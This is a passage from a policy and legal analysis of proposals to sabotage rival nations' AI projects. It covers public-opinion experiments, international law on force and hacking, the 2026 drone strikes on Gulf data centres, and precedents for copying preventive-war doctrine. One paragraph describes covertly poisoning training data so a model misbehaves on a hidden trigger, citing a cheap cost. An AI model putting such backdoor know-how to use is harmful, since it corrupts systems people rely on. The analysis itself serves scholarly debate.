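- Yudkowsky told readers to frame nothing as a conflict between national interests, and wrote that "anyone talking of arms races is a fool". The later paper is about an arms race between nations, which is a subject that defence analysts discuss every day.

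The 2025 paper also had a different audience from Yudkowsky's remark, one that the remark may never have shocked. When people on an online forum discussed the paper, one participant who worked in Washington policy circles was baffled that anyone had considered the remark a gaffe. Among security officials, this person said, the gaffe would be to call something a major threat to the nation and then promise never to use force against it. Another participant recalled people insisting that Yudkowsky's sentence was one of the worst things anyone had ever done for AI policy, and citing the mockery on Twitter as proof. Specialists in AI policy apparently considered airstrikes unmentionable, while officials had been talking for years about answering some cyberattacks with missiles.

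In December 2025, nine months after the paper, Delaney wrote that physical strikes on a rival's civilian AI projects were still "far outside the current Overton window", though he described cyberattacks as "already normalized". He added that accepted strategic logic can change quickly. If he is right about cyberattacks, advocacy can do little more to normalize the lower rungs of the escalation ladder, and the objection matters most for physical strikes, which the advocates favor least.

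AI also advanced greatly between the two proposals. In 2023 a commenter on LessWrong wrote that if the chance of catastrophe was about 1 percent, nearly everyone would agree that Yudkowsky's proposals were deranged, but that above 50 percent people would be ready to join a crusade against the machines. Someone who raised their estimate because of what newer systems could do might have become more tolerant of force without reading any strategy paper.

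The most likely explanation is that the speakers and the framing changed, and that people who work on AI policy became more willing to discuss force in public. None of the people in this episode was a politician, so this shift is weak evidence about the Overton window.

### What changes people's minds about a strike

Survey experiments can isolate causes that occur together in historical cases. The researcher describes an imaginary situation, varies one detail at random across respondents, and measures whether support for an attack changes.

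Tomz and Weeks (2013), in *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace*, asked people in the United States and Britain whether they would support a military strike to stop a country from developing nuclear weapons. Some were told that the country was a democracy and others that it was not. Support was about 13 percentage points lower in Britain, and about 11 points lower in the United States, when the target was a democracy. The strike was preventive, so this is close to the case of an unfinished AI project. Hearing that the country was a democracy mainly changed how threatening it seemed and whether attacking it seemed wrong. It had little effect on the losses people expected from the strike or how likely they thought it was to fail.

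The case for sabotage is aimed at exactly those two beliefs, so if Hendrycks and Khoja persuaded people of it, support for an attack would probably rise. Americans might also be readier to strike China than an otherwise identical democracy. Officials may be no more even-handed than voters, since in a later pair of experiments US State Department employees distinguished between democracies and other targets even more strongly than ordinary Americans did. Some scholars argue that such results partly reflect racial assumptions about the imagined country, which would be no less worrying here.

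The kind of attack also matters. In *Too brutal for war*, Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026) report a January 2023 experiment in which 1,046 Americans considered possible strikes on a Chinese or Russian munitions factory. The strikes varied in weapon, chance of success (65 or 95 percent) and number of deaths ("some", "many" or "a massive amount"). Each person rated twenty strikes, shown in pairs, and chose one from each pair, for a total of 20,920 ratings.

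The number of deaths affected support more than anything else. But when deaths and effectiveness were the same, people preferred cyberattacks, followed by conventional weapons, cluster munitions, chemical weapons, biological weapons and nuclear weapons. When a nuclear strike was very likely to work and a non-nuclear one was less likely to, they chose the non-nuclear one 76 percent of the time.

This helps the advocates, who also prefer cyberattacks and want to keep deaths low. Although cyberattacks rated best, respondents on average neither approved nor disapproved of them. Respondents were also imagining a war in which an American ally was already fighting. A peacetime attack on a company's data centre would presumably be harder to justify.

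Who advocates using force can affect public support for it, though perhaps not by much. Golby, Feaver and Dropp (2018), in *Elite Military Cues and Public Opinion About the Use of Military Force*, drew on nearly 12,000 interviews and found that senior officers could nudge opinion under certain conditions. Foreign approval may matter more. *Social Cues*, a study of humanitarian wars with experiments in several countries, attributes the influence of international bodies to the endorsement of other liberal democracies rather than to legality. That fits the importance of close partners in the disputes over self-defence and torture. In a survey of Brazilians and Chinese, UN approval affected support for using force more than whether the target was a democracy did. None of these experiments tested endorsements from an AI researcher or a former technology executive, and it isn't obvious that either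 would have a general's influence on questions of war.

Public opinion can in turn influence officials. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (2025) summarises an experiment on British parliamentarians and on government employees in Britain and the United States. Participants became significantly more willing to endorse using nuclear weapons first against a country that had none when they learned that the public supported it. An argument that persuaded the public to support sabotage might likewise make officials more willing to endorse it, even if they never read the argument.

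A rival's behaviour may persuade people more than any essay. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports a Gallup poll in which 48 percent of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled weapons and 39 percent supported it, until they considered that another country might be building them. Gallup ran the poll with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit that Schmidt founded. Americans have accepted preventive war before. Congress authorised the 2003 invasion of Iraq by large majorities, and Carnegie Council's *The Ethical Limits to Preventive War* cites steady public support for that war as a reason to ask whether democracies have any norm against preventive war.

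A fairly inexpensive survey experiment could test the objection directly. Researchers could give half the respondents an argument like Hendrycks and Khoja's and the other half an unrelated article, then ask everyone whether it would be acceptable for the United States to disable a Chinese data centre, and for China to disable an American one. If the argument made people more tolerant of both attacks, it would have changed their view of what states in general may do. Greater tolerance of only the American attack would mean that the argument had increased hostility to China more than it had changed any norm.

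### How far the idea had spread by late 2026

By late 2026 the idea of sabotaging rival AI projects had been in print for more than a year and a half, and people were repeating it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* treats the threat of sabotage as one of a handful of ways the future might go and says it "may be a default", but the paper favours an international halt to dangerous AI development. Many others repeated the idea to criticise it. Such repetition is weaker than support, although criticism can also make an idea familiar. Stokes went further in August 2026, recommending that officials rehearse an intervention against a Chinese project.

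There is less evidence that officials took the advice. The Center for AI Safety's advocacy arm sent the White House recommendations for the AI Action Plan, which came out in July 2025. The plan directs agencies to collect intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects, the bottom rung of the escalation ladder, but does not recommend sabotaging them.

By contrast, RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* notes that the plan begins by declaring that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. Pew Research Center (2026) was still quoting that language a year later to describe the government's position. The White House presumably had markets and technical standards in mind as much as weapons. But Hendrycks and Khoja say a bid for dominance would justify sabotage, so a Chinese official who accepted their argument could cite the first sentence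 of the American plan to support an attack on American projects.

On the public evidence, outsiders had recommended sabotage to officials, but officials had not adopted it. They could have done so in a less prominent document, and a public plan reveals little about what the Pentagon or the National Security Agency may be preparing in secret. But secret planning wouldn't do much to make sabotage respectable, and without a declared American doctrine, other governments have had nothing to accept or condemn.

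Its critics have begun to offer alternatives. Karl Mueller, one of the RAND authors who called the threat coercive, co-wrote one in April 2026. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to deter conflict over AI by making its AI industry more resilient. That comes close to the hardening that Hendrycks and his co-authors advise against.

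## What the law forbids, and what the 2026 strikes on data centres changed

Self-defence has a narrower meaning in international law than Hendrycks and Khoja give it when they apply the term to sabotage. A government that disabled a rival's AI project would have to give other governments a legal justification, and whether they accepted it would depend on what the government had done. Copying a file, corrupting a training run and firing a missile raise different legal questions.

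### The Charter and the *Caroline*

Since 1945, Article 2(4) of the UN Charter has prohibited "the threat or use of force against the territorial integrity or political independence" of another state. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". A state may also use force if the other state consents or the Security Council authorises it. But China is unlikely to consent to an attack on its data centres, and both China and the United States can veto a Security Council resolution.

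Taken literally, Article 51 allows a country to use force in self-defence only after it has been attacked. Many governments and lawyers find that too strict, and accept that a country may strike first when an attack is about to begin. Their usual test comes from the case of the *Caroline*, an American steamboat that had been supplying rebels in Canada. In December 1837 a British force crossed the Niagara River into the United States and burned it. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later told the British that they had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". The force also had to be no greater than the need.

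An attack on an unfinished superintelligence would normally fail this test. The builder has not attacked anyone and may not mean to, and in the meantime the rival could protest, negotiate, impose sanctions or demand inspections. One critic feared that an intelligence recursion would be over too quickly for anyone to react. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that under most projections it would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves rivals "plenty of time to disrupt" it. Rivals could also use that time to deliberate, which is some evidence that an attack would fail the test.

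Some lawyers read imminence more broadly, arguing that a country need not wait for an attack that would leave it unable to resist and may act at the last moment when acting would still work. This reading suits the advocates better, since a country that waited until a superintelligence had disabled its nuclear forces would have waited too long. But even this reading requires that an attack be on its way, because otherwise almost any large arms programme would justify a war. Grimal and Pollard, who would allow force against some threats that are not imminent, call their own position "highly provocative". They were also discussing whether an AI system could authorise such force, not whether a country could attack an AI project.

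Calling a bid for dominance an act of war does not justify attacking in self-defence, since that right under Article 51 depends on an armed attack. Two American law professors, Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, considered a similar case in a 2024 book chapter on cyber sabotage and the race for AI, which they summarise in the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*. They concluded that China's development of AI is "extremely unlikely" to amount to an imminent armed attack on the United States, or to a use of force, so Washington could not respond to it in self-defence. They were writing about AI research in general, and an announced plan to disarm everyone else would be a harder case.

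The ban on threatening force gets less attention than the ban on using it, but it matters to any plan for deterrence. In 1996 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, advised that threatening force is unlawful wherever using it would be. Governments often threaten one another and seldom face consequences in court. Still, if a US president announced that the United States would bomb any Chinese data centre running an intelligence recursion, the announcement alone would probably violate Article 2(4) of the UN Charter. An author who recommended the announcement would not violate the Charter, because it binds states. A threat to corrupt a rival's training data might not count as a threat of force, depending on how the law classifies the corruption.

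### From espionage to missiles

No general rule of international law forbids spying, although countries punish the foreign spies they catch. Governments disagree about whether hacking into another country's computers violates its sovereignty. Kurosaki (2026), in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*, sorts their positions roughly as follows:

- France and the African Union, which has 55 members, hold that any unauthorised access by a foreign state is unlawful, even if it does no harm.
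- Japan and most Western governments look for an effect, such as physical damage, a system that stops working or interference with the work of government.
- Britain does not accept that sovereignty is a separate rule in cyberspace, and the United States has avoided committing itself.

Suppose Chinese hackers copy an American company's model weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the finished AI, but leave the company's own copy working. China has broken international law as France interprets it, but probably not as Japan does. Britain would find it hard to make any legal objection.

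A saboteur can covertly poison the data from which an AI learns, so that the finished system performs badly or misbehaves when it meets a hidden trigger. Kurosaki cites researchers who showed that an attacker could have poisoned parts of the datasets behind major AI models for as little as $60. Corn and Jensen think that data poisoning, like the vast majority of cyber operations, is unlikely to be a use of force. It might still break the rule against intervention, which bars a state from coercing another over matters that the other is entitled to decide for itself. But they believe that precise, carefully designed operations could avoid breaking this rule too, and that international law would then leave such operations available as "policy options", though they add that they are not advocating them.

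Their conclusion is mainly about data, whereas a saboteur might prefer to ruin chips or cut off electricity. They also say that lawyers must judge coercion case by case, with hardly any state practice to guide them. Corn was once the senior lawyer at US Cyber Command, which would presumably carry out such operations. Lawyers from a country that is mostly a target of hacking might read the same rules more strictly, as the African Union's members evidently do.

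MAIM creates a further difficulty because it uses sabotage to send a message. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to respond to a dangerous project with escalating interventions that "communicate rising discomfort" and push the rival towards safer methods. On Corn and Jensen's account, an operation may become unlawful coercion if its purpose is to dictate what the other state does. A saboteur who only wanted a model to fail, and hoped nobody would notice, would have a better defence, though not a perfect one, since depriving a state of a choice that the law reserves to it may also count as coercion. By explaining publicly what sabotage is for, its advocates weaken the legal case for the operations that would otherwise be easiest to defend.

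A hypothetical case in the Cyber Law Toolkit's *Scenario 03* resembles the cyberattacks on power plants that Hendrycks favours. An intelligence service gets into a foreign power grid through tampered computers and blacks out tens of thousands of households, many of them for days, without breaking any equipment or injuring anyone. According to the toolkit, it is doubtful that this would be a use of force, and the lack of destruction counts strongly against calling it an armed attack. Some experts would still call it an armed attack if the disruption to critical infrastructure were severe, and more of them probably would if hospitals lost power and patients died.

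Cyberattacks can also cause physical damage. Many lawyers consider Stuxnet, the malware that wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant, a use of force, but Corn and Jensen note that no state has called it one. Code that turned off the cooling in an AI data centre until the chips burned would be similar.

A missile strike on a data centre is a use of force under any definition, and nearly always an armed attack. The distinction matters because most lawyers think a victim state may respond with force only after an armed attack. In its manual, the US Defense Department takes the minority view that any unlawful use of force can give rise to a right of self-defence. China could cite that manual to justify responding with force to fairly minor physical sabotage of its data centres by the United States.

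Self-defence doesn't cover the fear that a rival may lose control of its AI, because an accident is not an attack. A saboteur with that fear might have a stronger case in pleading necessity, which can excuse breaking a rule when nothing else would protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger. In 1967 Britain bombed the *Torrey Canyon*, a wrecked oil tanker outside its waters, to burn the oil before it reached the coast, and no government protested. A country might likewise be excused for hacking into a runaway AI system to shut it down. But Kurosaki calls the plea "narrow and contested", and it cannot excuse aggression, so it would be of little use to a government that had bombed a data centre in another country.

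### How a claimed right could become law

International law changes partly through custom. A customary rule forms when states generally behave in a certain way and do so believing that the law requires or permits it, a belief lawyers call *opinio juris*. Hackers working for governments often attack power grids and other essential services, but as the Cyber Law Toolkit explains, frequency alone cannot create a right to do so. No specific rule against such attacks has emerged either, partly because the victims have rarely condemned them.

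A state does little harm to a rule if it breaks the rule but denies doing so. The International Court of Justice made this point in 1986, in Nicaragua's case against the United States, and Kurosaki applies it to hacking. China denied taking the background-check records of more than 21 million people from the US government's personnel office. Russia denied the SolarWinds intrusion, in which hackers reached their victims through a software supplier. Neither claimed that states are entitled to do such things. A government weakens the rule when it openly claims a right to do them.

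Private authors can influence customary law only by persuading people. Courts may consult legal scholars' writings as evidence of what the law is, so Corn and Jensen's chapter might carry some weight, but a strategy paper by an AI researcher and two executives would carry almost none. Even official experts cannot create custom by agreeing on a text. In 2015 a UN group of such experts recommended that states not damage one another's critical infrastructure, but the recommendation remained voluntary.

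Advocates can therefore change the law only through governments, mainly by persuading them to claim the right openly. A president who declared that any state may disable an intelligence recursion would be proposing a new rule for other governments to accept or reject, even if the United States never sabotaged anything. The objection is strongest against such a declaration. Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to understand the escalation ladder, but Washington could explain it to Beijing in private, which would do far less to establish a general right.

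Openly claiming a right to bomb AI projects would not be enough to establish one. The right would need extraordinarily wide acceptance, because the ban on aggression is one of the few rules that states cannot agree among themselves to set aside. The rules on hacking are less settled, and a declared American doctrine might do more to change them.

For now, Kurosaki thinks, AI is pushing those rules in the opposite direction. Governments that used to want freedom to enter foreign networks now have their own model weights and training data to protect, which gives them a reason to prefer the stricter French view. The United States, for example, will struggle to call the theft of its own AI unlawful if it insists that hacking without visible damage is lawful. His evidence includes Pax Silica, an American initiative whose 24 signatories promise to protect sensitive technology from "undue access,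 influence, or control", and the Biden administration's since-rescinded export controls on advanced model weights.

His prediction may be premature. A government can guard its data centres without accepting that all hacking breaks the law, and some of the most capable hackers work for states that show no sign of stopping. But in the record he describes, no government claims a new right to sabotage AI projects. If the objection were right and the advocates were already influencing legal opinion, we would expect to see such claims.

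### The attacks on data centres in the Gulf

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran. The next day Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, starting fires and cutting off power. According to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026), Amazon said that drones had "directly struck" both and that a nearby strike had damaged a third site, in Bahrain. About 60 of the company's services in the region failed or faltered, according to The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*, and people in the Emirates had trouble using banking and food-delivery apps. Six months later, Amazon gave up trying to recover data stored only in one of its three Emirati zones, and its Bahrain region was effectively offline, according to *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers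 Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026).

American and Israeli forces also bombed at least two data centres in Tehran on 5 March, according to *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (Moffet and Travers, 2026). Six days later a missile, apparently American or Israeli, hit a data centre belonging to the state-run Bank Sepah, NDTV reported.

Iran also began to threaten American companies by name. On 11 March the semi-official Tasnim news agency listed dozens of regional facilities, including some of Google's and Microsoft's, as "Enemy Technology Infrastructure", according to The Intercept. On 31 March the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the force behind the strikes, named 18 companies, including Apple, Intel and Meta. Within days it claimed to have struck Amazon in Bahrain and Oracle in Dubai, and on 21 July it attacked Amazon's site in Bahrain again. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data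 centers strategic targets for cyber operations* reports that Iran also threatened a $30 billion AI data centre in the Emirates, part of the Stargate project, but did not strike it.

Iran gave varying reasons for the strikes. Iranian state television linked the March strikes to the data centres' role in "supporting the enemy's military and intelligence activities". At the end of the month the IRGC called American technology and AI companies "the primary element in designing and tracking assassination targets", according to bne IntelliNews' *IRGC threatens to strike US tech companies in retaliation for assassinations* (2026). *IRGC Attacks Amazon Data Center in Bahrain in Response to US Strikes* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, describes the July attack as a response to American strikes on the building site of a nuclear power plant. CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting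 ducks in the Iran war* (2026) reports that Iran also justified the attack by citing Amazon's cloud services for American military intelligence.

### Starting a war and choosing targets within one

International law has separate rules on whether a state may use force at all, set out in Articles 2(4) and 51 of the UN Charter, and on which targets it may attack. A state can obey one set of rules while breaking the other.

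Iran claimed self-defence for its attacks on its neighbours. According to Eghtesad Online (2026), its ambassador wrote to the United Nations that the Gulf states had let the United States attack from their territory, and cited a 1974 General Assembly definition under which allowing this is itself aggression. The Emirates had promised in January that nobody would use their territory against Iran, The National (2026) reported. Even if American air raids did come from bases in the Gulf states, Iran would have had to show that burning a commercial data centre was necessary to stop them.

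The United States also claimed self-defence. The US Mission to the UN's *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (2026) described the war as protecting Americans against "attacks and ongoing threats" from Iran. Both governments cited attacks that they said had already happened, which is a more conventional legal argument than claiming a right to prevent future ones.

Other governments mostly sided with the Gulf states. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2817* (2026) condemned Iran's attacks on seven countries as a breach of international law and affirmed those countries' right to defend themselves. It deplored deliberate attacks on civilian objects, including airports and energy installations. Data centres are not on the list, although "critical civilian infrastructure" could include them. Thirteen members voted in favour. China and Russia abstained, which AFP (2026)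 attributes to anger that the text left out the American and Israeli attacks on Iran. The vote is good evidence that governments reject the right Iran claimed against its neighbours, but it reveals little about their views on bombing data centres in particular. The resolution did not address the data centres in Tehran.

The rules on targets presume that buildings are civilian. An attacker may strike one only if it contributes effectively to military action and its destruction would bring a definite military advantage at the time. Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt apply this test in Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, leaving aside whether Iran could lawfully attack the Emirates at all. They argue that Amazon's contract with the Pentagon does not by itself make a data centre a lawful target, because the particular building must serve the military or be certain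 to do so later. An attacker also may not bomb a data centre to find out what is inside.

There is no public evidence that any military was using these data centres. The United States normally requires contractors to store military data on American soil or on its own bases, but armed forces like to run AI close to the fighting because long-distance connections add delay. Klonowska and Schmitt consider the strikes unlawful if the data centres had no current or planned military use. Moffet and Travers go further and call the strikes likely war crimes. They think there is too little information to judge the bombing in Tehran, though it risked being unlawful for the same reasons. Buzatu (*Bombing Clouds*, 2026) also finds that the public record does not show that the strikes on Amazon were lawful.

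A data centre that serves both soldiers and civilians is a harder case. According to Klonowska and Schmitt, the United States and Israel hold that military use of part of a building makes the whole building a lawful target, and that the attacker need not weigh the damage to civilian servers inside. The International Committee of the Red Cross and others say the attacker must weigh that damage. On their view, the attacker may have to use a cyberattack against the military servers if it would work, because a bomb cannot destroy one rack of computers and spare the next.

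The same rules would apply to an AI company in wartime. Anthropic's Claude, which American forces reportedly used to speed up their airstrikes on Iran, was built partly in an Amazon data centre in Indiana. The law scholar Ioannis Kalpouzos told The Intercept that past training would not make such a site a target, but it might become one if engineers there were currently training the model for use in military operations. So if the United States and China were at war, Chinese forces might lawfully attack an American data centre where engineers were adapting AI for the Pentagon, whether or not anyone there was building superintelligence. The same work would not permit an attack in peacetime, because the rules on targets apply only within an existing conflict and give nobody the right to start one.

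### Whether AI-sabotage advocacy influenced the strikes

Iran probably didn't need American strategists to give it the idea of bombing Amazon's data centres. It was already at war and was attacking its neighbours' refineries, oil exports and tourist sites. Data centres were expensive, important to the region's economies and easy to hit with cheap drones. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) blames Washington for making the data centres dual use, so that they served the US military as well as civilians. Iran's own explanation is similar.

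The reasons Iran gave have little to do with MAIM. It complained that American forces were using cloud services and AI at the time for purposes such as finding people to kill. In July, Iran again said it was attacking Amazon because the company supported the American military's use of AI, according to The New York Sun's *Tech Companies Increasingly Targeted as Satellite Images Back Up Latest Claims*. None of these statements mentions superintelligence or a rival's approaching dominance. Iran's choice of targets fits the same explanation, since it hit ordinary cloud facilities, which host banks and delivery companies, and spared the Stargate site.

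An Iranian planner might still have read *Superintelligence Strategy*, and governments don't usually credit the sources of their ideas. The threat against Stargate comes closest to what the advocates describe, but Stargate was also a conspicuous American investment, and Iran was threatening plenty of those. Evidence of influence would instead be something like a peacetime attack on a training site, or an official statement that a country may destroy a foreign AI project because of what the AI might become.

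The strikes may nevertheless have changed what people regard as normal. In December 2025 Delaney considered physical strikes on civilian AI projects far outside the Overton window. Within three months three governments had bombed data centres, although none is known to have hit a frontier AI project. *AI Sovereignty*, a paper published in June 2026, treats data centres that train and run military AI as plausible targets, and compares them to the airfields and missile silos on Cold War target lists. Stokes published his proposal in August, also after the strikes. If politicians now find it easier to talk about striking data centres, the war is at least as likely a cause as anything Hendrycks and his co-authors wrote.

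## Whether rival governments copy a doctrine of preventive attack

Iran found its own reasons for bombing data centres. China and Russia have more reason to be interested in MAIM, because Hendrycks and his co-authors expect them to be among the saboteurs. If well-known Americans keep arguing that a state may disable a rival's AI project, Beijing or Moscow could use the same argument to claim that right publicly. Either government could also build the means to carry out such an attack without announcing it, or hide and harden its own projects to protect them from sabotage.

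A rival creates a mirror-image doctrine only if it claims the same right to attack and uses it against the state that first claimed it. A government can plant malicious code in American power stations without defending the practice in public, or move its data centres into a mountain without claiming any right. Both steps can still frighten the other side, and outsiders would find them harder to trace to anything an American wrote.

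### How one side's precautions alarm the other

A "security dilemma" arises when the steps one state takes to protect itself leave other states less safe, even if it means them no harm. The political scientist John Herz named the problem in 1950, and Robert Jervis, also a political scientist, later explained how it can escalate. In Jervis's spiral model, a government arms because it is afraid. Its leaders know they are not planning to attack anyone and assume their rival knows this too. So when the rival arms in response, they see hostile intent rather than fear. The rival's leaders reason the same way, and both countries end up with more weapons, less security and a worse opinion of each other.

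Jervis contrasted the spiral model with a deterrence model, in which wars begin because an aggressor doubts that anyone will resist. The two models imply opposite policies, because a threat restrains an aggressor but confirms the fears of a government that was only frightened. The case for MAIM relies mostly on the deterrence model. If the spiral model describes the United States and China better, a public threat to sabotage Chinese AI would give Chinese officials another reason to prepare sabotage of their own.

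Whether an arms spiral levels off depends on how strongly each side reacts to the other. The mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson modelled arms races as a series of such reactions. In a simplified version, suppose the United States adds 10 units of preparation, and each side answers every new unit from the other with half a unit. China adds 5, the United States adds 2.5, and so on, until the total settles at 20. If each side answers with 0.9 of a unit, the total reaches 100, and if each answers with a full unit or more, it keeps growing. Public advocacy could therefore do harm even if it gives no one a new idea, by making the same precaution look more hostile and the reaction to it stronger. A shared understanding of what each side will tolerate could also weaken the reaction, as the advocates hope.

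Jervis thought the security dilemma was worst when attacking is easier than defending and nobody can tell which of the two a state is preparing for. Sabotage of AI seems to meet both conditions. Advocates of sabotage themselves say that AI projects are easy to damage. A hacker who breaks into a Chinese data centre to watch a training run can often ruin the run as well, so an engineer who discovered the hacker would have little reason to assume that watching was the only aim.

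Hiding and hardening AI infrastructure can also give a rival a reason to attack. If China moved its largest training runs into tunnels, American officials might suspect it of trying to escape the standoff, which would give them a reason to strike before the tunnels were finished. Hendrycks and his co-authors advise against heavy fortification partly for this reason. Michael Mazarr, a RAND analyst, fears that under MAIM each side would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia". Yet his paper *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends that the United States hide, disperse and harden its AI infrastructure, as one part of an alternative built on promises of restraint. Whether rivals see a buried data centre as defensive or as a bid for dominance may depend on what its owner has been saying.

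The spiral model's assumption that both sides act only out of fear may also be too charitable. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, a Tsinghua University collection by Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), the Peking University political scientist Qi Haotian warns that the two countries could "win the race but lose security" in military AI. But he denies that this is simply a security dilemma, because each country also wants to use AI to shift the balance in its own favour. If so, some of the fear is justified, and better communication would remove only the unjustified part.

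### The American doctrine of 2002

The best-documented precedent is the National Security Strategy that George W. Bush's administration published in September 2002. The administration called its doctrine preemption, but the philosopher Steven Lee calls it a strategy of preventive intervention. He quotes its central promise, that "America will act against such emerging threats before they are fully formed", and considers the 2003 invasion of Iraq its first application.

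The administration reasoned that the old test of imminence assumed an enemy whose armies and fleets would give some warning. Terrorists and "rogue states" with nuclear, biological or chemical weapons might give none and might not care about retaliation, so it wanted to adapt the idea of an imminent threat to what such enemies could do. It foresaw that others might copy the argument and said that nations should not use preemption as a pretext for aggression, but it gave no test for telling a pretext from a genuine case.

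The doctrine was meant for use against weak enemies. Kissinger, in *The Rules on Preventive Force*, held that the question of preventive force doesn't arise with an established major nuclear adversary. He reasoned that if such a country thought its weapons were very vulnerable, a threat to strike first might tempt it to strike first itself. Moscow had hinted at attacking China's nuclear sites in 1969, but China's arsenal was then small and new. MAIM's advocates propose threats between the kind of powers Kissinger excluded, though against data centres rather than missiles. China could make far more use of MAIM than Iraq could of the American argument in 2002.

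### The governments that borrowed it

Critics of the Bush doctrine usually give Russia as their first example. In the summer of 2002, Moscow accused Georgia of sheltering Chechen fighters in the Pankisi Gorge, near the Russian border. On 11 September, nine days before the White House published its strategy, Vladimir Putin warned that if Georgia did not stop the fighters from raiding Russia, Russia would act in self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter. Putin could have known of the doctrine, because Bush had previewed it in a speech at West Point that June. But Putin was complaining about raids that he said had already happened and that Georgia had failed to prevent, which is much closer to the American case against the Taliban in 2001 than to a claim about emerging threats.

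India compared itself with the United States more explicitly. Jaswant Singh, the finance minister, said in autumn 2002 that any nation had the right to preemption, not just one. The following April, with American troops in Iraq, the foreign minister, Yashwant Sinha, said that India had a better case for preemptive action against Pakistan than the United States had against Iraq. American officials replied that the situations were not comparable. India did not attack, and the two armies agreed to a ceasefire in Kashmir that November. In 2019, when Indian aircraft bombed what India called a terrorist camp at Balakot in Pakistan, its foreign secretary called the raid "non-military preemptive action". India was responding to a suicide bombing that had killed about 40 Indian paramilitary police, and it said that more attacks were coming.

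Australia's prime minister, John Howard, said in December 2002 that he would strike terrorists in a neighbouring country if they were about to attack Australia and he had no alternative. Seven weeks earlier, bombs in Bali had killed 202 people, 88 of them Australian. Howard's condition was close to the traditional test of imminence, although he also wanted international law to change. Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and the Philippines objected, while Washington defended him. He never carried out such a strike.

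America's enemies echoed its doctrine most plainly. A North Korean official remarked in February 2003 that preemptive attacks were not the exclusive right of the United States. In 2004 Iran's defence minister, Ali Shamkhani, said that some Iranian commanders did not regard preventive operations as an American monopoly. Neither remark makes much sense without the American doctrine, but both were closer to retorts than to policies. North Korea's more important response was to keep building a bomb, which it tested in 2006, and it had been putting military sites underground for decades. It is therefore an example of all three responses, although its bomb programme and underground sites began long before Bush took office.

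Russia used the language of prevention again over Ukraine. On the morning of the invasion in February 2022, Putin described the growth of NATO as a threat to Russia's existence that would only get worse, and said that he had no other way to defend the country. In May he called the invasion a preemptive rebuff to aggression. He also gave other reasons, including the defence of two separatist regions that Russia had just recognised and the removal of supposed Nazis from the government in Kyiv. He mentioned the Iraq war in his February speech, but as an example of American lawlessness. The invasion came twenty years after the American strategy, and a resemblance after that long is weak evidence of copying.

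### Whether a new norm was forming

By the middle of the decade, observers disagreed about whether these statements showed growing acceptance of preventive war. The American Interest's *The Future of Preemption* (2005) argued that after the failure to find weapons in Iraq, international agreement to another preventive war would be "close to impossible". Half a year later, Dombrowski and Payne (2006), in *The emerging consensus for preventive war*, were startled to find that a sizable number of states and international organisations now agreed that the danger of a calamitous surprise attack might justify preventive strikes on terrorists or their sponsors. Governments had resisted the Bush doctrine, and resisted it more when Bush applied it to Iraq, but Dombrowski and Payne thought a new norm might be forming.

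Both could be right, because a government can accept the principle of preventive attack and still reject the invasion of Iraq. Dombrowski and Payne add that states still disagreed about who should decide on an attack and who should carry it out. This was the main point in dispute. In 2004, a panel appointed by the UN secretary-general accepted that preventive force might sometimes be necessary, but wanted the Security Council to authorise it. The following year, the world's governments declared at a summit that the existing Charter was sufficient for the full range of threats. A norm that lets the Security Council authorise preventive strikes would not help a country that wanted to sabotage an American or Chinese AI project, because the United States and China can each veto the Council's decisions.

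Fisk and Ramos (2014), in *Actions Speak Louder Than Words*, went further than Dombrowski and Payne and described preventive self-defence as a cascading norm, in Finnemore and Sikkink's sense. Fisk and Ramos wrote about the war on terror and drones, and their title suggests that conduct spreads the norm. Britain's killing of Reyaad Khan, a British member of Islamic State, in a drone strike in Syria in August 2015 fits their argument. David Cameron told Parliament that the strike was self-defence against attacks Khan had been planning. Britain had not previously carried out such a strike outside a war it was fighting.

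Still, a cascade requires a large share of the world's governments, and only a few had used armed drones in this way. Drones were also becoming cheaper and easier to buy, and a government may use a new weapon without changing its mind about when force is right. Most of the targets were members of armed groups, whom few governments wanted to defend, but more governments would defend a company that employs thousands of engineers in California or Hangzhou.

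If Fisk and Ramos are right about conduct, the first state to sabotage a rival's AI project and admit it will do more to spread the practice than essays advocating it. Ramos makes a related argument in a book about sovereignty, which, according to a review for E-International Relations, finds that actions reshape norms when the new norm is prominent and consistent with norms that states already hold, and when the international environment is hospitable. Sabotage of AI projects meets these conditions only in part. The idea is well known among specialists, but few other people have heard of it. It is consistent with what intelligence agencies already do in secret, but it conflicts with the equal sovereignty that China and most developing countries insist on in public. Rivalry between Washington and Beijing makes the environment fairly hospitable.

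How other states react may matter more than what the powerful state does. When Israel threatened to bomb Iranian reactors in 2008, the law scholar Anthony Clark Arend worried that the norm against aggression was weakening. Duck of Minerva's *Global Norm Decline* (2008) replied that a norm survives violations as long as other states treat them as violations. By that standard, the norm has survived Russia's borrowing of the doctrine. In March 2022, 141 governments voted in the General Assembly to deplore the invasion of Ukraine, and five voted against.

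### Whether the borrowers needed an American model

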